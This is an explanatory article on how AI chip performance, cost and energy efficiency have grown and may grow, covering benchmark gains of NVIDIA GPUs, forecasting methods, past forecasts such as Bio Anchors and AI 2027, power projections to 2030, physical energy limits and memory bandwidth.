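When companies run trained models, the actual gain can be much larger than the data sheet suggests, or about the same. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia claims software and hardware upgrades allow Blackwell Ultra GB300 to dominate* reports that the GB300 ran the DeepSeek R1 model 45% faster than the GB200 in MLPerf, a widely used set of industry benchmarks. This is close to the 50% advantage in peak FP4 speed that DataCenterNews US gives.

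SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reported a different result for a larger model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running on racks of 72 GPUs. An hour on a GB300 costs 1.2 times as much as an hour on a GB200, so a chip 1.5 times as fast should do 1.25 times as much work per dollar. The GB300 did up to 2.31 times as much. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the GB300's larger memory, which let engineers divide the model's work across the rack in a more efficient way that did not fit on the GB200.

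The gap between peak and delivered gains is widest in comparisons with the H100. In tests from February 2026, SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack ran up to 65 times as fast as H100s when both used FP8, and up to 100 times as fast when the GB300 used FP4. By peak speed, a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in FP8 and 7.6 times as fast when it uses FP4. The H100s ran well-tuned software, so poor tuning does not explain the result.

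The connections between chips are part of the explanation. Models such as DeepSeek R1 consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In a GB300 rack, 72 GPUs share fast links, so engineers can spread the experts across all 72. Each GPU then reads fewer weights from memory and uses them for more requests at once. H100 servers normally link only eight GPUs this way, and traffic between servers is much slower.

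The phrase "up to" accounts for the rest, because the gain depends on how quickly users need their replies. A provider can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, and older hardware loses most of its output when each user needs a fast reply. Suppose that a group of old chips produces 1,000 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 20 a second, but only 10 per chip when each user receives 100. If new chips produce 5,000 and 1,000, their output is five times as high for slow replies and 100 times as high for fast ones. According to a summary of the tests posted on the forum SemiWiki, the gain in tokens per dollar over the H100's generation ranged from 9.7 to 65 times across different reply speeds.

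Measurements of energy per task show a similar gap. AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, imitates AI agents whose long tasks accumulate over 100,000 tokens of context. The system can save its earlier calculations instead of repeating them at every step, so performance depends heavily on memory. NVIDIA reports that in the first published results, a GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H100-generation systems. Peak speed per watt rose only about 4.5 times, with the newer chip in FP4 and the older one in FP8.

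NVIDIA claims still larger gains for its next generation, Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an NVIDIA preview from August 2026, projects a cost per token up to 35 times lower on Rubin than on the GB300, although Rubin's peak FP4 speed without sparsity is only 2.3 times as high. NVIDIA chose the workload, and "up to" again refers to the most favourable case.

Software improvements make it hard to tell how much of a measured gain comes from the chip. DataCentreNews UK reports that NVIDIA said new software improved the GB200's performance on fast replies by up to five times in four months. Benchmarks run at the start and end of that period would give very different results for the same hardware.

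### Why there is no doubling time for delivered performance

Estimating a doubling time requires results from many chips on the same test. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak speeds partly because no benchmark covers GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Workloads also keep changing. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced a benchmark for coding agents in August 2026 because, they write, long agent sessions had come to dominate the work of running AI models since November 2025. In their test, a system can reuse more than 95% of the context it has already processed. A chip that handles short chats well may do poorly on this workload, so results from the older tests and the new one can't simply be combined into a single trend.

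One alternative is to estimate delivered performance from several items on the data sheet. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that combines arithmetic speed, memory and the links between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to sales data and estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Most of that growth came from buying more chips. Dividing the first figure by the second removes that effect and leaves a 1.8-fold gain in agent capacity per unit of 8-bit speed, a gain that the doubling times for speed do not include.

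## 2020 to 2030: forecasts of AI chip efficiency and how they have fared

Anyone who plans a data centre or predicts when AI will reach some level of ability has to estimate how much computing a dollar or a watt will provide several years from now. The simplest method is to extend the past trend to a future date. Wright's law instead bases the forecast on how many chips will have been produced by then, and engineering models estimate how far chips can improve before they reach a limit. Forecasters have used all three methods for AI chips, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

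### Calendar time or cumulative production

In its general form, Moore's Law says that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. With r for the yearly fall on a logarithmic scale:

cost = starting cost × e^(−r × years)

Wright's law replaces years with cumulative production, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made. Theodore Wright proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936:

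cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, for example, cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that companies learn by making things. Under the calendar version, cost keeps falling whatever companies do.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and several rivals on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. For each past year, it fitted every formula to the earlier data only and then forecast the years that followed. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a formula can match the past closely and still predict badly. One formula that combined the two laws did so, and the paper dropped it from the comparison.

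Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's Law was nearly as accurate except at long horizons, where it did noticeably worse. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws perform alike. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a constant rate g, its logarithm rises linearly with time, so both laws give the same forecast, with w = r/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, with Wright's law very slightly more accurate.

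Moore's Law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate, which could happen to AI chips. If performance per dollar improves by 40% a year while chip production grows by 65% a year, Wright's law implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of computing by 37%. If yearly production then stayed level for five years, cumulative production would only triple. Moore's Law would still predict a 5.4-fold gain in performance per dollar, but Wright's law would predict a 2.1-fold gain. Historical tests of the two laws cannot show which forecast to trust, because production of the technologies they cover rarely stopped growing.

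### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a forecast based on Moore's Law is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost − average yearly fall + random shock

A forecaster who fits an ordinary trend line treats a bad year as temporary and expects progress to catch up. In a random walk the loss is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

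A forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the forecaster has estimated the average yearly fall from a limited record and repeats any mistake in it every year. Suppose the record contains n yearly changes and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. For a forecast h years ahead:

expected squared error = K² × (n − 1)/(n − 3) × (h + h²/n)

In the last bracket, the h term comes from accumulating shocks and the h²/n term from error in the estimated rate. The typical error grows with the square root of h at first, and almost in proportion to h once the forecast period is longer than the historical record.

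The price of a transistor gives a worked example. The record covers 38 years, so n is 37. The price fell by an average of 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, or 39%, and K was 0.24. For a forecast five years ahead:

predicted fall = e^(0.50 × 5) = 12-fold

expected squared error = 0.24² × 36/34 × (5 + 25/37) = 0.35

typical error = √0.35 = 0.59

A 95% band extends about two typical errors either way, so its ends are the central forecast multiplied and divided by e^1.18, or 3.2. The forecast is therefore that transistors will become 4 to 40 times cheaper in five years. The range is this wide even though the record was one of the longest in the data.

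Real errors were larger still, because shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next. After adjusting for this, Farmer and Lafond could match the errors of more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The same adjustment widens the transistor band to between 2.6-fold and 57-fold.

Two of their other findings matter for AI chips. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so a steep trend was no safer to extend than a shallow one. The estimated rate depends only on the first and last costs in the record, so a forecaster of AI chip prices would get very different answers just before and just after a new generation went on sale.

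### A model built from engineering limits

Neither law can predict when a trend will end. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, tried to do so by modelling what makes a GPU fast. The researchers started with 21 features and kept two, the number of cores and the process size, which is the length in the name of the manufacturing generation. From 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 they estimated:

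speed ∝ cores^0.92 × (process size)^(−0.40)

Increasing a GPU's core count tenfold makes it 8.3 times as fast, and shrinking its process size to a tenth makes it 2.5 times as fast if the core count stays the same. Together, core count and process size accounted for 95% of the variation in speed.

The researchers then extended both trends until each met a limit. They assumed that process size would stop falling at about 0.7 to 3 nanometres. Designers could still add cores after that by using fewer transistors in each, but only down to some minimum. Because nobody knows either limit exactly, they ran 1,000 simulations with different values. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in about 2033. Speed then levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32, or about 5 to 50 times the A100's speed on its ordinary cores.

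It is too early to check those dates. Two years after the forecast was published, the B200's tensor cores reached 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, more than twice the forecast's highest ceiling. This does not refute the forecast, which covers only FP32 performance on ordinary cores, but it does show that the ceiling is not a limit on AI computing.

Using process size is also a weakness, since a generation's name could reach 0.7 nanometres while its transistors still had room to shrink. Epoch AI anticipated this objection and showed that the sizes in the names had so far fallen along with the smallest dimension of real transistors. That supports using the names for past GPUs, but the 0.7-nanometre limit is well outside the range of the data.

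An engineering model can include only the improvements its builders think of. This one also left out chips stacked in three dimensions and slower growth in research spending, which would push the result in opposite directions. Its main advantage is that each assumption is visible, so a critic can change one and see how far the end date moves.

### What earlier AI forecasts assumed about chips

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's Law back to the mechanical calculators of around 1900 and argued that the rate of growth was itself rising. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, 2021) cites a later chart of this kind that covers 120 years. Kurzweil's argument has some support, since Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over very long periods find faster-than-exponential growth.

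In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000 by Epoch AI's estimate and ran 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10^13. The prediction was about 600 times too high, a gap that would take more than 18 years to close at one doubling every two years. Gaming cards delivered more calculations per dollar than the H100 but still fell far short of the prediction.

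The researcher Ajeya Cotra used a much slower rate in a 2020 report, often called Biological Anchors. The report estimated, partly by comparison with the brain, when developers could afford enough computing to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double about every 2.5 years. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra wrote that this was slower than Moore's Law but faster than the doubling every three to four years seen from about 2008 to 2018.

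The assumption has held up well and is very close to the doubling time of 2.46 years that Epoch AI later measured. Epoch AI's prices for the years after the report imply that the GB300 of 2025 gave 3.7 times the performance per dollar of the A100 of 2020, a doubling about every 2.6 years. The faster 1.7-year doubling among chips sold from 2023 to 2025 covers a short period with a single large change of generation.

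The report's conclusion held up much less well. Cotra's central estimate for transformative AI fell in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, considers that estimate no longer plausible. The review compares Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by the researcher Tom Davidson, with later measurements. It finds that both forecasts were close on computing per dollar and on companies' willingness to spend, but that they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was 200% a year.

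The forecasters had expected effective computing, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the growth measured in the review was 10.7-fold. Algorithms explain about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. When a critic put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date is not reliable either, because measurements of algorithmic progress are very uncertain, but the change shows that an accurate hardware forecast can be of little use when another input is wrong.

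At the time, a critic writing as Nostalgebraist described Cotra's model as little more than an assumption that Moore's Law would continue. The critic also briefly warned that the algorithmic estimate rested on very little research, which turned out to be the more important objection.

### The compute forecast behind "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied its assumptions about hardware. Dean measured the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total processing performance, and split the growth into two parts:

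growth in AI computing = 1.35 (performance per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip production) ≈ 2.2-fold a year

The first number extends a trend that Epoch AI had measured. Dean estimated the second from the supply chain. TSMC's lines for joining processors to memory and the factories that make high-bandwidth memory could each roughly double their output every year, but newer chips would be harder to make, which would reduce the gain to about 65%. Dean also assumed that computing per dollar would improve about 1.4-fold a year, and that energy efficiency would improve 1.26-fold a year, doubling every three years.

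Several of the predictions can now be compared with measurements:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | Over 15 million |
| Yearly growth in new AI computing | 2.2- to 2.4-fold | About 2.5-fold |
| FP16 speed of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU | 6 quadrillion FLOP/s | 4 quadrillion FLOP/s |
| Power for all AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | Probably about 25 gigawatts |

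The figure for the world stock comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At the growth rate Dean expected, reaching 15 million instead of 18 million amounts to a delay of less than three months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) likewise concluded that compute had grown mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the size of the largest training run. Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, it estimated that progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. The group was grading its own predictions, but the independent sales data support its conclusion about hardware.

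The Rubin forecast was too high because NVIDIA used the new chip's resources differently than Dean expected. Dean predicted that Rubin would be 2.4 times as fast as the B200 in FP16, but it is about 1.8 times as fast. In FP4 without sparsity, however, it is 3.5 times as fast. If the forecast hadn't specified a number format, it could have been judged either too high or too low.

Dean's power forecast contained the largest error. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips in Epoch AI's database need over 10 gigawatts. That is about 670 watts for each of the 15 million H100-equivalents, close to the H100's rated power of 700 watts, so the 10-gigawatt figure seems to leave out cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of chips by 2.5 to estimate the needs of a whole data centre. Applying that multiplier gives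 about 25 gigawatts, or 1,670 watts for each H100-equivalent, compared with the 750 watts Dean had allowed.

The mistake was in the starting level. At Dean's assumed rate of improvement, a factor of 2.2 in watts per chip equals almost three and a half years of progress in energy efficiency. Some of the difference may also be due to how power is defined, since data centres do not run every chip at its full rated power all the time.

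Dean's forecast for a single company looks more accurate. He predicted that the leading AI developer would be using about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and internally expects to reach the low double digits in 2027.

### A worked forecast for 2030

How much electricity will AI need in 2030? Over the four years from 2026, if computing grows by a factor of G each year and energy efficiency doubles every T years:

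growth in power use = G^4 / 2^(4/T)

Published estimates of T include 1.57 years for the best NVIDIA GPUs in FP16, 2 years for leading AI chips generally, and the 3 years that Dean assumed. For G, Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, whereas the computing power of all newly sold AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. The table uses both rates:

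| Efficiency doubles every | Efficiency gain by 2030 | Power growth if computing grows fourfold a year | Power growth if computing grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years | 5.9 times | 44 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 64 times | 9.8 times |
| 3 years | 2.5 times | 102 times | 15.5 times |

Growth in computing affects power use more than the rate of efficiency improvement does. Moving from the fastest to the slowest rate of efficiency improvement raises power use by a factor of 2.3, while moving from 2.5-fold to fourfold growth in computing raises it by a factor of 6.6. With fourfold growth, even the best published efficiency trend offsets less than a third of the doublings in computing.

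Each of the three doubling times is an average for a different set of chips, so together they do not form an error band. A four-year error band as wide as the one for transistor prices would have an upper end about eight times its lower end. Energy efficiency probably varies less than prices do, but the uncertainty about it is still likely to be larger than the table suggests.

The published rates can be checked against data on large data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. By the ratio rule, efficiency has doubled 12/7 − 12/10 = 0.51 times a year, or once every 1.9 years. That is close to the middle row, but if both figures have been rounded to the nearest month, the true answer could be anywhere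 between 1.4 and 3 years. The records may also belong to different sites.

Fourfold growth until 2030 is itself doubtful. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. A 44-fold increase would bring each company to about 240 gigawatts, and a 102-fold increase to about 560. Dean projects total US generating capacity of 1,350 gigawatts for 2027, so a single company would need 18% to 41% of it.

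Cost estimates lead to a similar conclusion. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that, on recent trends, the largest system for training AI would cost $140 billion in 2028, a sum it describes as barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it describes as impossible unless AI becomes much more capable. Chip production could also slow growth. Dean expected a shortage of the most advanced wafers to cut yearly growth in AI chip output from 65% to about 25% after 2027.

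Chip efficiency becomes more important once one of these limits applies. Suppose electricity for AI can grow only tenfold by 2030. Computing could then grow 58-fold (2.8-fold a year) if efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, 40-fold (2.5-fold a year) if it doubles every 2 years, and 25-fold (2.2-fold a year) if it doubles every 3 years. If spending stopped growing, *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that growth in training compute would fall from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, because it would come only from improvements in performance per dollar.

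### How far to trust a trend

The best argument for extrapolation is that technological trends have outlasted many confident predictions of their end. These include the expected end of optical lithography in the 1980s and the last international roadmap's forecast that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021. Epoch AI cites the 2022 edition of that roadmap's successor, which expected shrinking to level off around 2028. These forecasts had good technical reasons behind them, but experts can foresee obstacles more easily than the inventions that will overcome them, and extending a trend does not require knowing what those inventions will be.

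Experts can also have reasons to be biased. Farmer and Lafond point out that, for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They accept that trends sometimes break, and their data include several clear examples. But the breaks were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless, and the measured error bands already include the resulting errors.

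The best argument against extrapolation is that those measurements come mostly from successes. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which technologies to remove. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which also favours technologies that companies kept making. The problem is extreme for Moore's Law, which people chose to study after it had already succeeded.

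Because of this selection, error bands should be wider than the published ones and should probably leave more room for slower improvement than forecast. The selection does not show that any particular trend is about to end. Chips have improved for far longer than most technologies in these datasets, so the objection is weaker for chips than for a new technology.

Changing definitions are a bigger problem for AI chips. Nagy and colleagues warn that a transistor in a modern circuit is a different product from one sold separately decades ago, although both count as one unit. For AI chips the unit can change within two years, as Rubin's gains in FP16 and FP4 show. If analysts are free to switch to whichever measure is still rising, a trend can appear to continue until every measure stops rising.

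A forecaster can avoid this by choosing the measure in advance. The B200 of 2024 delivers 2.25 trillion FLOP/s per watt of rated power in FP16, without sparsity. If that efficiency doubles every 3 years, the best NVIDIA GPU of 2030 will deliver about 9 trillion. If it doubles every 2 years, the figure will be 18 trillion, and if it doubles every 1.57 years, about 32 trillion. The B300, released a year after the B200, was slightly less efficient in FP16, so efficiency fell behind all three forecasts in the first year.

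## 2026 and after: physical limits, memory and who sets the pace

Rubin, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2026, is further behind those forecasts than the B300. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA raised the chip's rated power by 500 watts to 2,300 watts, partly to stop large customers from choosing AMD. That figure is unofficial, but if it is right, Rubin performs 1.7 trillion FP16 operations per joule, compared with 2.25 trillion for the B200. The slowest forecast implied about 3.6 trillion for 2026.

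Rubin does better in FP4. Without sparsity it performs 15 trillion operations per joule, about 1.8 times as many as the 1,200-watt B200. The energy per operation is:

2,300 watts / (35 × 10^15 operations per second) = 66 × 10^−15 joules

That is 66 femtojoules (fJ). The same calculation gives 575 fJ for an FP16 operation.

### The least energy a bit can cost

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory cell by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, and at absolute temperature T that takes:

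minimum heat = k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

An FP4 operation on Rubin takes 23 million times the minimum energy calculated for 300 kelvin (27 °C), a gap of about 24 doublings in efficiency. Ordinary transistors cannot close the whole gap, because one operation needs many switches and each switch has to be reliable.

The chance that thermal noise flips a bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At Landauer's limit the chance is one-half, so the bit stores nothing. If a tenth of Rubin's 336 billion transistors switched two billion times a second, the chip would make about six million errors a second at an energy of 30 kT, about one a minute at 50 kT, and practically none at 100 kT.

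In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) take 100 kT, or about 0.0004 fJ, as the practical minimum energy for reliable logic. In their simulations, the best current transistors use 0.03 to 0.05 fJ per switch, about 100 times that minimum. The researchers add that neural networks tolerate some errors, so hardware for them could use less than this minimum.

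### A floor for today's technology

Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, included both costs in an estimate of how efficient chips of the current type could become:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost per switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire per switch, and V is the voltage. The table gives the paper's ranges for an ideal chip that works on 4-bit numbers, and the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

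| Quantity | Current chips | Range at the limit | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 0.03 to 0.05 fJ | 0.00003 to 0.001 fJ | 0.00017 fJ |
| Switches per operation (N) | | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 200 picofarads per metre | 20 to 200 | 63 |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Voltage (V) | 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

(The current energy per switch comes from Mamaluy and colleagues.)

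The range for N starts from a simple 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors. Typically a tenth of them switch at each step, so at least 30 transistors must switch for each operation. Real chips also need control circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, although a 16-bit multiplier should need only about 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the minimum per operation.

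With the middle values, transistors and wires each use about 0.05 fJ per operation. Ho and colleagues also sampled random combinations from the ranges and got an average total of 0.21 fJ per operation, or 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. The average energy is higher than the sum of the middle values because, in many combinations, either the transistors or the wires use far more than their middle value and account for most of the total.

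They left out leakage after checking its size. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older, flat ones, they would waste 520 watts. Fin-shaped transistors, which chipmakers adopted in the 2010s, reduce this to about 0.01 watts.

Katti and colleagues give a much higher floor of around 100 fJ per operation. They cite Ho and colleagues as one source, but that paper's central estimate is only 3.4 fJ, even for 16-bit numbers. Rubin already uses less than 100 fJ per operation in FP4, based on its data sheet and reported power.

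### How many doublings remain

Ho and colleagues concluded that chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. To compare the H100's 16-bit speed with a 4-bit limit, they assumed that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. On Rubin it needs about a ninth, so Rubin's remaining potential gain is 310-fold if the comparison uses FP4 but only 170-fold if it uses FP16.

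The table uses FP4. Its first row replaces the middle values for wires and voltage with projections from the 2022 international roadmap. Ho and colleagues treat these projections as the pessimistic end of their ranges. In the roadmap, wire capacitance does not improve for 15 years, voltage falls only to 0.6 volts, and transistors remain far enough apart to need 190 nanometres of wire per switch.

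| Assumed floor | Energy per operation | Gain left after Rubin | Doublings | Years at one per 2 years | Years at one per 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap's wires and voltage | 4.2 fJ | 16 times | 4.0 | 8 | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation worse | 1.1 fJ | 62 times | 6.0 | 12 | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 0.21 fJ | 310 times | 8.3 | 17 | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation better | 0.04 fJ | 1,500 times | 10.6 | 21 | 32 |

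The range of dates, from 2034 to 2058, is too wide to predict the year progress will stop. The number of switches matters most because it multiplies both transistor and wire energy. Cutting it tenfold adds 3.3 doublings. Voltage matters nearly as much because wire energy depends on its square. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.24 volts reduces wire energy to about a sixth, but leakage has kept voltages high since the mid-2000s.

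The floor also applies only to digital chips that lose the energy of each switch as heat and keep memory separate from the arithmetic circuits. Reversible circuits would recover most of that energy, and Landauer's limit does not apply to operations that erase nothing. Analogue circuits avoid most of the switching. Mamaluy and colleagues describe a design that replaces the thousands of switches in a digital multiplication with a few transfers of charge, but it would need transistors that chipmakers have not yet optimised for the purpose.

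A US Department of Energy roadmap calls for chips to become 100 times as energy-efficient in ten years and 1,000 times in twenty. Efficiency would have to double every 1.5 years in the first decade and every three years in the second. Measured from Rubin, the 20-year target is beyond the central estimate of the floor, so meeting it would probably take a different kind of hardware.

### The cost of moving data

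Arithmetic is often the part of a calculation that uses the least energy. Ho and colleagues collected rough energy figures for modern chips, which the table converts to the energy used to handle one 16-bit number.

| Task | Energy | Compared with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 150 fJ | 1 |
| Send the number across a chip | 9,600 fJ | 64 times |
| Read it from DRAM | 80,000 fJ | 530 times |
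| Send it to another chip | 16,000 to 160,000 fJ | 110 to 1,100 times |

A chip needs less reading energy per operation if it uses each number many times after reading it from memory. Reading one weight in NVIDIA's 4-bit format (4.5 bits with its share of the scale) takes about 22,500 fJ. When a language model writes one token for one user, the chip uses that weight for just two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so reading takes over 11,000 fJ per operation. Serving 170 users at once lowers this to 66 fJ, which is still all the energy that Rubin's power budget allows per operation at peak speed.

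Ho and colleagues calculated a minimum energy use that leaves out the energy needed to read memory, because they treated the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as representative of the whole chip. If reading memory does not come to require less energy, many workloads will stop gaining efficiency long before transistors reach their limit.

Memory also explains why Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that a whole system uses 10,000 to 100,000 fJ per operation, far above the data-sheet figures. If Rubin generated text for a single user while drawing its full rated power, it would use about 34,000 fJ per operation, because its arithmetic circuits would be idle most of the time while data arrived from memory.

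Brains also use more energy to communicate than to compute. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the grey matter of the human cortex spends about 1.67 watts on communication and 0.05 watts on computation. They also cite a projection that, by around 2035, the world will use more energy to move bits than to compute with them.

### How memory bandwidth limits the gain

Rubin's FP4 speed without sparsity is 3.5 times the B200's, but its memory bandwidth has grown less. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* gives 8 trillion bytes per second for Blackwell Ultra, the same as for the B200, and 22 trillion for Rubin. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 trillion for Rubin, 2.4 times Blackwell's figure.

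A simple case shows which of these numbers a user would notice. Suppose that a model has 100 billion weights, which take up 56 billion bytes in FP4, and that one user sends it a prompt of 10,000 tokens and gets a 500-token answer. The chip can process the whole prompt together, so arithmetic sets the time:

10,000 tokens × 2 operations × 100 billion weights = 2 × 10^15 operations

Memory bandwidth determines how long the answer takes, because generating each token requires reading all 56 billion bytes of weights again. The last column shows a hypothetical Rubin chip whose arithmetic takes no time.

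| Stage | B200 | Rubin | Rubin with instant arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 0.20 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 0 |
| Writing the answer | 3.52 seconds | 1.46 seconds | 1.46 seconds |
| Total | 3.72 seconds | 1.52 seconds | 1.46 seconds |
| Speed relative to the B200 | 1 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |

Rubin finishes this task 2.4 times as fast as the B200, and it would be barely faster even if its arithmetic took no time. The gap between the speedup in arithmetic and the speedup on this task would widen if the trends for the best NVIDIA GPUs continued for ten years, with arithmetic speed doubling every 1.32 years and memory bandwidth every 2.68. Arithmetic would become about 190 times as fast, but the task would run only 14 times as fast.

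Serving several users together reduces the data read per user, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But it still has to read each user's saved context separately. If each context is a billion bytes, going from one user to 100 raises the data read at each step from about 57 billion bytes to 156 billion. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that inputs for AI agents are growing from at most about 32,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 400,000, so saved context will make up a larger share of the data read.

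Another answer is to use different chips for the two stages. NVIDIA planned a chip called Rubin CPX for reading prompts. SemiAnalysis lists it with 20 quadrillion FP4 operations per second but only 2 trillion bytes per second of bandwidth, from a cheaper type of memory. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*, reports that NVIDIA has since postponed the chip, possibly until its 2028 generation, Feynman. NVIDIA is instead promoting chips from Groq, which speed up the writing stage by keeping data in fast memory on the chip.

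### Stacked memory and optical links

Rubin's designers moved memory closer to the processor and widened the connection between them. The package holds eight 12-die stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026). HBM4's connection is twice as wide as the previous version's, as Peddie notes in *Rubin makes inference a rack probem*.

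Over longer distances, light can carry data with less loss than copper wire. Hashrate Index says NVIDIA's newest network switch, with its optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, is five times as power-efficient as earlier ones. Patel, Xie and Nishball reported in *Nvidia* (March 2026) that NVIDIA would also use such optics to join several racks of GPUs into one system, first with Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, and then with Feynman. Ho and colleagues excluded optical links from their definition of current technology, so such links could improve on their floor for wires.

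### The four-die chip and the delayed rack

NVIDIA originally planned Rubin Ultra for 2027 with four processor dies, 16 memory stacks and about a terabyte of memory in one package. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis said NVIDIA had cancelled that design in favour of a version half the size (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*).

The reported problem was that the package's base bent in several directions under the four dies, so the dies did not make full contact with it (龙, 2026, *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn). TSMC is developing a replacement that uses large rectangular panels, but plans volume production only for late 2028 or early 2029.

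NVIDIA's loss of performance depends on whether it is measured per package or per board. SemiAnalysis said that the new chip would be half as fast, a figure that describes a single package. Wccftech reported that NVIDIA would put two of the smaller packages side by side on each board, which would keep the board's planned computing speed and memory. Data would still have to travel further between packages than within one, which usually uses more energy. Critics told SemiAnalysis that the change had been public since March.

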